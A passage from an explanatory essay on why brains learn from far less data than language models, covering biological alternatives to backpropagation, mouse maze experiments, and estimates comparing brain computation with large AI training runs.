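BabyLM's organizers took this view when they allowed unlimited epochs, reasoning that people can keep learning from their memories. Bazin and colleagues object that the organizers gave no evidence for this claim. They argue that a model trained for ten epochs on 100 million words has an advantage over a child, who hears each sentence once. The rat experiments support the idea that brains repeat experience, but nobody knows whether children's brains repeat whole sentences or only the gist.

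Byrnes also applies his objection about imagined practice to repeated text. He accepts that training for four epochs is useful to an engineer who is short of data, but thinks it is largely irrelevant to comparing people with AI, because people have to stop taking in new experience while they go over a memory.

This is a good point about deliberate rehearsal, such as playing chess in one's head, but it applies less well to the replay that researchers have recorded in rats. That replay takes a fraction of a second and mostly happens while the animal has paused or is asleep, and a sleeping brain has little sensory input to miss.

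A commenter on the same essay asked whether people might unconsciously run through experiences orders of magnitude faster than real life. Byrnes finds this implausible. The brain does do something like this when it replays experiences at 20 times normal speed, but a night is too short for replay to add thousands of repetitions of everything a child hears.

Counting repetitions as data would not close the gap either. If we counted each of a 12-year-old's 100 million words 17 times, the total would be 1.7 billion, and Qwen 3 would still have trained on about 16,000 times as many words.

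## Is the brain's rule for changing synapses better than backpropagation?

No evidence so far shows that the brain's rule is better by enough to explain much of the gap in sample efficiency. No rule that researchers think a brain could use has matched backpropagation in the largest networks. One such rule, prospective configuration, learns faster than backpropagation in small networks under conditions like an animal's, such as learning from one example at a time. Animals can learn some things from a single event, but this is probably due more to specialized memory and good priors than to a better general rule.

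### Which synapse deserves the blame?

When a network produces an error, its learning rule has to determine how much each synapse contributed. This is the credit-assignment problem, and it arises even in a chain of three neurons.

Suppose neuron A sends a signal to B, and B sends one to C. A's activity is 1, the A–B synapse has a strength of 0.5 and the B–C synapse has a strength of 2. If each neuron multiplies its input by the strength of the synapse, B's activity is 0.5 and C's is 1. The correct output is 2, so the error is 1. Doubling the strength of either synapse would fix it.

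Backpropagation compares how much a small change to each synapse would affect the output. Strengthening B–C by 0.01 raises C's activity by 0.005, while strengthening A–B by 0.01 raises it by 0.02. A–B therefore gets four times as large a change:

- change in B–C = learning rate × error × B's activity = 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05
- change in A–B = learning rate × error × strength of B–C × A's activity = 0.1 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2

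The new strengths are 2.05 and 0.7, and C's activity rises to about 1.44. In a deep network, the same calculation runs backward from the output, one layer at a time. Testing each synapse separately would give the same information, but it would take one test per synapse, which is impractical in a network with billions of them.

### Why brains probably can't do exactly this

The change in A–B depends on the strength of B–C, a different synapse. A computer can look this number up, but a neuron sends its spikes in one direction and has no known way to read the strengths of synapses further along. *The neural coding framework for learning generative models* lists this "weight-transport problem" among several objections. A neuron's synapses also couldn't change until the error had come back through all the later layers. In backpropagation the error changes only the weights, while feedback in the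 brain also changes how neurons fire.

In a 2020 review, *Backpropagation and the brain*, Timothy Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argued that the last difference could be part of the solution. If feedback changes a neuron's activity, the size of the change could give nearby synapses roughly the same signal that backpropagation would.

### Rules a brain could use

The simplest proposal is to send the error back through connections with random strengths. *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) showed that this can train networks with several layers. In the chain, the error might return to B multiplied by 1.5 instead of 2, so A–B would change by 0.15 instead of 0.2. If the random number were negative, A–B would at first change in the wrong direction, but with more training B–C would eventually become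 negative too, and the feedback would then change A–B in the right direction.

Random feedback works less well on hard problems. In 2018, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested it on ImageNet. A network trained this way classified about 7% of new images correctly, compared with 29% for the same design trained with backpropagation. Will Xiao and colleagues came much closer to backpropagation's accuracy by giving each feedback connection the same sign as the matching forward connection, though not the same strength.

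Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio proposed in 2017, needs no separate error signal. The network settles into a stable pattern of activity, then settles again after its output is nudged slightly toward the correct answer. Each synapse strengthens if its two neurons are more active together after the nudge than before. With a very small nudge, the changes to the synapses match those of backpropagation.

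In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and separate neurons signal the errors in these predictions. The network first adjusts its activity to reduce the errors, and then each synapse changes according to the error and activity next to it. Under certain conditions this also approximates backpropagation. *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (2026) describes a more realistic model of the cortex that uses error neurons and learns continuously, without separate phases for acting and learning. When the error signal is weak, its learning is close to backpropagation.

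A rule that approximated backpropagation perfectly would need as much data as backpropagation does, so a rule would have to do something different to explain the brain's sample efficiency.

### Prospective configuration

Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, argue that predictive coding does exactly that when the error signal is strong. Earlier researchers had tried to keep activity from changing much before the weights did, in order to stay close to backpropagation. Song and colleagues think the change in activity is what makes learning faster. They call the principle prospective configuration, and it works in three steps:

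1. Fix the input neurons to what the network received and the output neurons to the correct answer.
2. Let the neurons in between change their activity until the total squared prediction error stops falling.
3. Change the synapses so that the network will produce this activity by itself next time.

The paper's example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. The bear should stop expecting the sound and keep expecting the smell.

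In the simplest version, one input neuron connects to one middle neuron, which connects to two outputs, and every weight is 1. The table shows the predictions after one update with a learning rate of 0.2, assuming neurons simply add up their inputs.

| | Sound | Smell |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction before learning | 1 | 1 |
| Correct answer | 0 | 1 |
| After backpropagation | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| After prospective configuration | 0.85 | 0.97 |

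Backpropagation weakens the connection from the river to the middle neuron, which both predictions share, so the bear also expects less salmon. In prospective configuration, the middle neuron's activity first falls from 1 to two thirds. This would make the smell prediction too weak, so the network strengthens the connection to the smell while weakening the one to the sound. Its update is smaller overall, but it also lowers the smell prediction less, even relative to its correction of the sound prediction. For each point that the sound prediction falls, the smell prediction falls by 0.17 points, compared with 0.56 for backpropagation.

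### How large was the advantage?

Song and colleagues compared the two rules on several tasks that resemble an animal's situation:

- learning from one picture at a time instead of averaging over a batch
- switching back and forth between two tasks
- relearning categories after the labels changed
- learning from few pictures per category
- three simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart

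Prospective configuration did better on all of them and on a standard test with small color photographs. But the results are curves of error and reward and don't include the factor by which the rule reduces the number of examples needed, so they can't be compared directly with the gap in sample efficiency between brains and machines.

Most of the picture tests also measure speed rather than sample efficiency. The networks went over the same 60,000 pictures of clothing 64 times, and the researchers averaged the error over all the passes. A rule that needs fewer passes saves time, but it still uses all 60,000 pictures. The tests with few pictures and the control problems are more relevant, because in those, networks using the better rule learned more from the same amount of experience.

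The networks were tiny. The standard one had 32 neurons in each hidden layer and about 27,000 connections, and the deepest had 15 layers with 64 neurons in each hidden layer. Song and colleagues chose small networks deliberately, because large ones classify more than 95% of the clothing correctly with either rule. The task may just be too easy for large networks to show a difference between the rules, but it remains open whether the advantage holds in networks that are large, as the brain is.

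They also found signs of prospective configuration in people. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, 24 people moved a stick toward a target while a force pushed it one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. They then had a single trial with the "blue" force on a red background, and afterward they moved differently on blue trials too. A small network with prospective configuration reproduced this, because the force activated the neuron that stood for the blue situation. The same network with backpropagation did not, because nothing blue was on the screen, so the synapses from that neuron did not change. But a different network that received the force as an input could also work out which situation it was in, so the result does not rule out backpropagation in general.

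### Deeper networks

*Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (Innocenti, 2025) is the most thorough test of predictive coding in deep networks. Networks with more than about ten layers had been very hard to train this way, because activity faded or exploded as it passed through the layers and took too long to settle. By rescaling the connections and adding shortcuts between layers, Innocenti trained networks of more than 100 layers that did about as well on simple image tasks as networks trained with backpropagation.

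The thesis also explains why studies disagree about whether predictive coding learns faster than backpropagation. Predictive coding is faster when training steps are small and training starts near a flat region of the loss, where backpropagation gets only a weak signal about which way to change the weights. Modern networks already avoid most of this problem. They start far from such regions, their shortcut connections keep the signal strong, and their optimizers (the programs that turn gradients into weight changes) speed up in flat regions.

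Innocenti concludes that predictive coding currently offers no practical benefit over backpropagation at scale, and that nobody knows whether it can train a standard transformer. Special hardware might help, because the settling is slow to simulate on ordinary chips. *Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation* (2026) explores this possibility. But a faster chip would only reduce the time needed for each example, and the network would still need as many examples.

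### Learning from a single event

The brain has at least one rule that works in a single trial. As a mouse explores a new place, a silent neuron in its hippocampus can suddenly become a place cell. Katie Bittner and colleagues described the rule behind this in 2017. A strong, long-lasting electrical signal in the neuron, called a plateau potential, changes the synapses that were active within several seconds of it. Researchers can produce the same effect by injecting current into the cell, as *Rapid memory encoding in a recurrent network model* explains. In older theories, synapses change only after two neurons fire together many times.

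*Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* reports that, on average, a new place field appeared after about 23 laps of a track, and the neuron had been active at that spot in only about one earlier lap. So the synapses change in one lap, although the mouse has usually run many laps by then.

This looks more like a fast memory than a better general learning rule. The plateau potential triggers storage in the neuron, often in response to input from a neighboring brain area, but it does not identify which of many synapses in earlier layers caused a mistake. A machine can also store one event quickly and easily, by saving it to memory or taking one very large training step. It is harder to do this without damaging older knowledge, and the brain's rule has the same difficulty. *The calcitron* describes how a second plateau potential at a nearby spot moves the place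 field there, overwriting the first. *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* found that weak synapses tend to strengthen and strong ones to weaken, which would help a neuron replace an old memory with a new one.

### Ten rewards in a labyrinth

*Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studied faster learning of a more complex task. Mice wandered overnight in a dark maze with 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, one of which supplied water. The shortest route to the water required six correct choices in a row, each among three options. After about ten rewards, the ten thirsty mice were making roughly a third as many wrong turns as at first, and they soon took the perfect route most of the time. At least five of them improved suddenly, as if they had understood the maze's layout.

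Six three-way choices amount to 9.5 bits (6 × log₂3), or about one bit per reward. Rosenberg and colleagues contrast this with a common laboratory task in which a mouse turns a small wheel one way or the other depending on where a light appears. The wheel task involves only one bit, but a mouse may need 5,000 rewards over several weeks to learn it and still makes many mistakes. Measured in bits per reward, mice learn the maze about 5,000 times as efficiently as the wheel task.

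A better synaptic rule probably doesn't explain such a difference, unless mice use very different rules for the two tasks. Burrowing animals have evolved to find their way through tunnels, but they have no natural reason to connect lights with wheels. The mice in the maze also had nearly identical habits, such as alternating left and right turns and rarely doubling back, which Rosenberg and colleagues suggest may be innate. The mice explored about twice as efficiently as a random walker, mostly because of these habits. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* similarly found that mice learn the shortest way to shelter by exploring, before anything has threatened them. They have to learn the layout, but they don't have to learn that a short escape route is a good one.

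Counting only rewards also leaves out most of the data. A mouse makes about 2,000 choices an hour in the maze, and each can teach it something about the layout. In *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) used computer models of mice in another maze to estimate when the learning happened. Much of the learning seemed to happen before the first reward, while the mice were building a model of their surroundings.

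The same laboratory has tested whether this requires the hippocampus and its fast memory. In Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues' *Mice in the Manhattan Maze* (2024), normal mice learned a nine-turn route in about ten round trips, and new routes the next day in about three. Mutant mice born without a hippocampus and with little neocortex took two to three times as long to solve the maze, but they also learned several routes and got faster at new ones. According to the 2026 study, they were slower mainly because they explored inefficiently. One-shot changes in hippocampal place cells may help a normal mouse, but they cannot be essential for learning a maze this quickly.

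### Could backpropagation be the better rule?

Hinton spent decades looking for the brain's learning rule, and long expected that making artificial networks more like the brain would improve them. He changed his mind in 2023. He argued that the brain has about 100 trillion connections, while the largest language models had at most about a trillion. Yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times as much as any one person, so backpropagation may be better than the brain's rule at storing a lot of knowledge in few connections.

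If both figures are right, GPT-4 stores more than 10,000 times as much knowledge per connection as a person. But this measures how well a learner uses its connections, not its data. Language models also train on thousands of times as many words as a person encounters, so even if they know hundreds of times as much, they learn less from each word. Backpropagation could be the better rule for a small network with a lot of text, and the brain's rule could still be better for a huge network with little experience.

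The essay replying to Byrnes gives a different reason to doubt that the brain has a much better rule. Biological rules have to work with noisy, imprecise parts that can use only local information. Computer chips don't have these limits, so a rule designed to work within them is unlikely to beat one that can use exact information from the whole network.

Improvements to the optimizers used with backpropagation have been modest too. Adam, introduced in 2014, adjusts each parameter's step according to its recent gradients. Muon, from 2024, treats each layer's grid of weights as a whole and evens out the update so that a few strong patterns don't dominate it. Moonshot AI reported in 2025 that Muon needed about half as much computation as Adam to reach the same loss. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues tuned both sides of such comparisons more carefully and found that Muon and similar optimizers had a smaller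 advantage, which fell from 1.4-fold in models with 100 million parameters to 1.1-fold in models with 1.2 billion. When a model reads its text only once, less computation also means less data, but these reductions are tiny next to a 100,000-fold gap.

### A different kind of algorithm

Byrnes also thinks the brain has a better algorithm, but he means much more than the rule for changing synapses. He believes the brain runs an undiscovered form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which a learner plans with a world model. According to the essay replying to him, he thinks this explains most of the gap, and doubts that the goals evolution built into the brain are a large factor.

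Besides lifelong learning and planning, he points to what he calls "true" imitative learning, which language models have and people lack. A language model learns to write by predicting what people wrote, so it can use a good prediction directly as its own writing. A child who hears a sentence still has to learn how to make the sounds, and has to want to say it.

This view fits the maze experiments better than a superior synaptic rule does, because the mice seem to have learned quickly by building a model of the maze and using it. It also fits the results from Atari games, where programs with world models need far less play than DQN did. Those programs train their world models with backpropagation, so their success suggests that better planning and practice can save a lot of data without a new rule for changing synapses.

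A claim about an algorithm that nobody has found is hard to test. The clearest evidence against Byrnes would be a system built from known methods that passed his driving test by learning to drive in 30 hours after a simulated childhood. The mutant mice are a narrower problem for any theory that gives the neocortex the main role in fast learning, because they built a usable model of a maze with almost no neocortex.

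## Does the brain save data by spending more computation?

The brain probably does more computation on each word than a language model does in training, but less in total. A central estimate is that a brain performs about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in 32 years, while the largest known training run took about 500 times as many. This suggests that the brain has a better algorithm, not just more computing power. This conclusion is far from certain, because plausible estimates of the brain's computation differ by a factor of 10,000 and no model has the same abilities as a person.

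### Algorithm or hardware?

Suppose Carla, David and Emma start out knowing equally little about a subject and get the same exam mark. Carla read ten textbooks at a minute a page. David read one textbook at ten minutes a page, so he used a tenth of the data but did as much thinking as Carla. Emma read one textbook at a minute a page, so she must have a better way of studying.

Likewise, if a brain needs less data only because it does more computation on each example, its advantage is hardware. It has a better algorithm if it needs both less data and less computation.

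### How much computation does a brain do?

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The most detailed attempt to express the brain's abilities in FLOP per second is by Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* The main calculation counts signals passing through synapses:

1. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses.
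2. A spike reaches each one about 0.1 to 2 times a second, which gives roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second.
3. Reproducing the effect of each signal might take 1 to 100 FLOP, so the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second would probably be enough for a computer to match the brain, given the right software, and puts the chance that it would need more than 10²¹ at under 10%. These figures estimate how much arithmetic would be enough for a computer, which may differ from how much the brain does. They also leave out memory and the speed of moving data, which often limit computers more than arithmetic does.

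Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, multiplied 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by a billion seconds (about 32 years), a rough estimate of how long a person takes to reach peak productivity. The result, 10²⁴ FLOP, is called the lifetime anchor. It is one of several starting points Cotra used to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI system that transforms the economy.

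### Comparison with the largest training runs

The largest training run of known size is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Newer models have probably used more. An unofficial estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos assumes 300 megawatts of chips with a peak speed of 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Three months at 40% of that speed comes to about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The table compares Grok 4 with a billion seconds of brain activity. It also includes Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's estimate of the computation needed to simulate the brain as a network of spiking neurons, as reproduced in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*.

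| Estimate | Brain, FLOP per second | Brain, total FLOP | Grok 4's training compared with the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low | 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 times as much |
| Carlsmith, central | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 times as much |
| Carlsmith, high | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 times as much |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁷ | Half as much |
| Carlsmith, unlikely to need more | 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | One 2,000th as much |

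Throughout Carlsmith's main range, the brain uses less computation than Grok 4's training did. It would use more only if it did over 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Sandberg and Bostrom give higher figures than that for more detailed simulations, up to 10²⁵ FLOP per second for one that includes the brain's chemistry. But those are estimates of the computation needed to copy a brain's biology, much of which may have nothing to do with thinking.

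The comparison is also weak because the size of the largest training run depends on what companies can afford. In 2020, Cotra noted that the lifetime anchor was about ten times the computation used for AlphaStar, the largest run of 2019. Since then, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, or roughly 10,000-fold in total (Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*). The largest training run now uses much more computation than the brain, although brains haven't changed. A fair comparison would use the smallest training run that produces a person's abilities, and nobody knows how large that is.

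### Computation per word

By age 18, a person has lived for about 570 million seconds and encountered about 200 million words. That is one word every 2.8 seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second the brain does 2.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for each word.

Training an ordinary language model takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to change the parameters. The largest Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, so training it takes 2.4 × 10¹² FLOP per token, or 3.2 × 10¹² per word. The last model in the table is hypothetical, with 10²⁷ FLOP spread over 100 trillion tokens.

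| Learner | Words | Total FLOP | FLOP per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult aged 18, low estimate | 200 million | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 2.8 × 10¹³ |
| Adult aged 18, central estimate | 200 million | 5.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Adult aged 18, high estimate | 200 million | 5.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPT-3 | 225 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| Llama 3.1, largest | 11.7 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 × 10¹² |
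| Hypothetical 2026 model | 75 trillion | 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10¹³ |

The brain does more computation per word than any of these models, even on the low estimate. On the central estimate, it does about 900 times as much per word as Llama 3.1 but encounters 59,000 times fewer words, so its total computation is 67 times smaller. On the high estimate, the brain's total is slightly larger than Llama 3.1's, so extra computation could in principle account for the whole difference in data.

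These figures count all of the brain's activity as language processing, although most of it is for other things, such as seeing and moving. The result changes greatly if input from the other senses also counts as data. If a person takes in 100 billion tokens by adulthood, which is within Patel's range for all the senses, the brain does about 5.7 × 10¹² FLOP per token, about twice as much as Llama 3.1. If vision alone supplies 600 trillion tokens by age 12, as the recalculation of LeCun's estimate implies, the brain does thousands of times less per token than Llama 3.1. The brain therefore does more computation per word, but it may not do more per piece of data.

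### Giving a model the brain's budget

Another way to separate algorithm from computation is to look at a model that used about as much computation as a brain. The smallest Llama 3.1 has 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the central estimate for an 18-year-old's brain.

With that amount of computation, the model was trained on about 56,000 times as many words as the 18-year-old had encountered. It writes fluent English and can produce more facts than most people, but it is much worse at learning a job or carrying out a long project. If the central estimate is right, total computation does not explain the difference.

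However, the brain divides its computation very differently, with about 12,500 synapses for each of the model's parameters. An artificial network with 100 trillion parameters would use 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per token, so 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP would be enough for about 950 million tokens, or three to four passes through an adult's 200 million words.

Developers could not match the brain's data efficiency just by computing more on each word, since even Kim and colleagues' best method for unlimited computation reduced the data needed only about fivefold. So if the brain does save data this way, it must learn far more from the same computation than known methods do, which would mean it has a better learning algorithm.

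### Slow neurons and 20 watts

The brain does a lot of computation, even though its parts are slow and it runs on about 20 watts. Its synapses work in parallel, so 100 trillion of them, each receiving one spike a second, handle 100 trillion signals a second. The central estimate of the brain's computing speed is about half the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a chip that companies use to train AI, when the chip works with 8-bit numbers.

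The brain's energy use is much better known than the amount of computation it does. At 20 watts, it uses about 5,600 kilowatt-hours in a billion seconds. The 300-megawatt training run described above would use about 660 million, or nearly 120,000 times as much. The training run would use more because it does more operations, and perhaps also because each operation takes more energy. The table shows how the contribution of each factor depends on the brain's speed.

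| Brain, FLOP per second | Operations in the training run, compared with the brain | Energy per operation, compared with the brain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 130,000 times as many | About the same |
| 10¹⁵ | 1,300 times as many | 90 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ | 13 times as many | 9,000 times as much |

If the low estimate is right, chips are already about as energy efficient as the brain, and nearly all of the difference comes from how many operations each learner needs. If the high estimate is right, most of the difference comes from the brain's hardware. The brain's low power use therefore does not show that it has an efficient algorithm.

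### Could one gaming computer be enough?

Byrnes guessed in 2025 that an AI system with human-level abilities and speed could be trained from scratch and run on only about one gaming graphics processor. If so, such systems would be very cheap to build once somebody found the right algorithm.

A good gaming processor can sustain roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so it would take about 320 years to perform the lifetime anchor's computation. If the brain does only 10¹³ FLOP per second, the same processor could finish in a little over three years. Byrnes's guess can therefore be right only if the brain's useful computation is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range or a computer can learn with less computation than a brain.

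Memory is another obstacle. At 4.7 bits each, 100 trillion synapses hold about 59 terabytes, roughly 1,800 times the 32 gigabytes or so of memory in a high-end gaming processor. For the brain's algorithm to fit, Byrnes would have to be right that much of the brain's detail is unnecessary.

Cotra also doubted that training could take so little computation, and put the middle of the lifetime estimate at about 10²⁷ FLOP, 1,000 times the anchor. This was partly because the models of the time needed far more data than a person, and partly because human products, by one rough comparison, tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts. Cotra remained skeptical even of the higher estimate, because it still implied a good chance that companies could already have afforded to train a system that transformed the economy, and none had done so.

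Byrnes objects that the data needs of existing models are weak evidence about an algorithm like the brain's, which would presumably need about as little data as the brain does. This is a fair reply, since later training runs have passed 10²⁴ FLOP many times over without testing any such algorithm. But his objection gives no reason to expect that one gaming processor would be enough. Byrnes says he bases his guess less on sample efficiency than on his views about what the brain computes.

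### Do methods that save data cost more computation?

The essay replying to Byrnes reaches the opposite conclusion about how much computation AI needs. It argues that most of the gap in sample efficiency comes from unfair comparisons, and that most ways of closing the rest of the gap, such as world models, search and synthetic text, use more computation. It concludes that training human-level AI will probably take at least 1,000 times as much computation as the best consumer processor could provide, so governments could still regulate AI by controlling access to large amounts of computing power.

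The savings so far mostly fit this pattern. The best Slowrun ensemble reduced the text needed 12.9-fold, but its networks processed 96 billion tokens in total. An ordinary model that read 12.9 times as much text once would process 1.3 billion tokens. If the networks were the same size, the ensemble would use about 74 times as much computation.

Some methods could save both data and computation. Lee and colleagues' grids of cells helped models reach the same performance faster, but the benefit shrank in later tests with better starting parameters. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes the more radical approach of training extremely large networks on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets, and changing the parameters in very large steps. The essay suggests that this would push a network toward solutions that generalize as people do. Nobody has shown that it works at the scale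 of a leading model.

The brain is the main objection to the view that saving data must take a lot of computation. If 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match it, then some algorithm reaches human abilities with little data and about 10²⁴ FLOP, far less than current training runs use. The essay's argument is a reasonable forecast for improvements to known methods, but it does not establish a minimum amount of computation for every possible method.

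Evolution used much more computation to find that algorithm. Cotra estimates that the nervous systems of our ancestors and their contemporaries performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP in total. Developers would have to account for this computation if they had to repeat the search. If neuroscientists or AI researchers can work out the design in another way, developers need only enough computation for the learning within one lifetime.

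### Why inefficient training can still pay

Dwarkesh Patel thinks the gap in data is real, and that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether", because making models larger can cut the data they need only about tenfold. One reader replied in the comments on his site that skills may not improve in proportion to the drop in loss, so a small further drop might suddenly make a model much better at learning from its prompt. This is possible, but it would help with learning after pretraining and would not reduce the data used in pretraining.

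Patel thinks inefficient training can still be profitable because a company can run many copies of one model, spreading the training cost over billions of sessions. *The data black hole at the center of AI* contrasts this with a person who had to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent developer. That person would be a poor investment because they would have little working life left and could work on only one project at a time.

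An example shows how large this effect can be:

- A person's 10²⁴ FLOP of brain activity, spread over 80,000 hours of work in a career, comes to about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per hour.
- A model's 10²⁷ FLOP of training, spread over a billion sessions, comes to 10¹⁸ FLOP per session.

If each session did an hour's worth of human work, the model would use less than a tenth as much training computation per hour of work as the person, despite using 1,000 times as much overall. The calculation leaves out the cost of running the model and of paying experts to provide examples.

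The argument is strongest for common tasks. Training a skill would cost a million times as much per session if only 1,000 sessions ever used it as it would if a billion did. Spreading the cost over many sessions also doesn't help with a problem that nobody anticipated during training. Patel expects many jobs to involve such problems every day and predicts that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in mid-2026.

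### Does the gap mean human-level AI is far off?

Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the gap as evidence that human-level AI is not imminent, because nobody knows how to close it. Byrnes agrees that current algorithms lack something fundamental, but is much more worried that somebody might find it soon.

Not knowing how to solve a problem is weak evidence about how long the solution will take. New methods can spread quickly once they work. In 2025, for example, reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checked answers became a central part of training at all the leading laboratories. Bouchard's argument also depends on what "human-level" means. Sample efficiency is part of the definition if the term means learning any new job as quickly as a person does, but if it means doing difficult work as well as people do, a model might reach that level by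 using far more data.

Mathematics is a clear example of the second possibility. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal in a contest for the world's best school students. By late 2026, AI models had also proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to settle. Leading models train on far more text than any mathematician could read, so excellent work in mathematics does not require human sample efficiency.

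Mathematics suits a sample-inefficient learner unusually well because a computer can check many proofs automatically. A model can make its own practice problems and learn from huge numbers of attempts without new outside data. Most work lacks such reliable feedback. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six leading models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees (Epoch AI's *Our latest work*).

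Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that better sample efficiency would not solve this problem, because many tasks lack the necessary data, which even a learner 1,000 times as efficient would need. The internet contains plenty of advice about negotiating or raising money for a company, but few step-by-step records of people doing it. Reed expects AI systems to acquire these skills mainly by working in the real economy, where the responses of customers, voters and opponents show what succeeds.

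This is a good argument against expecting an AI system to master every job from inside a data center, but sample efficiency still matters. Once a system starts work, each negotiation provides some data, and a system that needs ten negotiations to learn the job will become competent much sooner than one that needs a million. Reed doubts that AI researchers could develop such a fast learner without a wide range of real problems to test it on.
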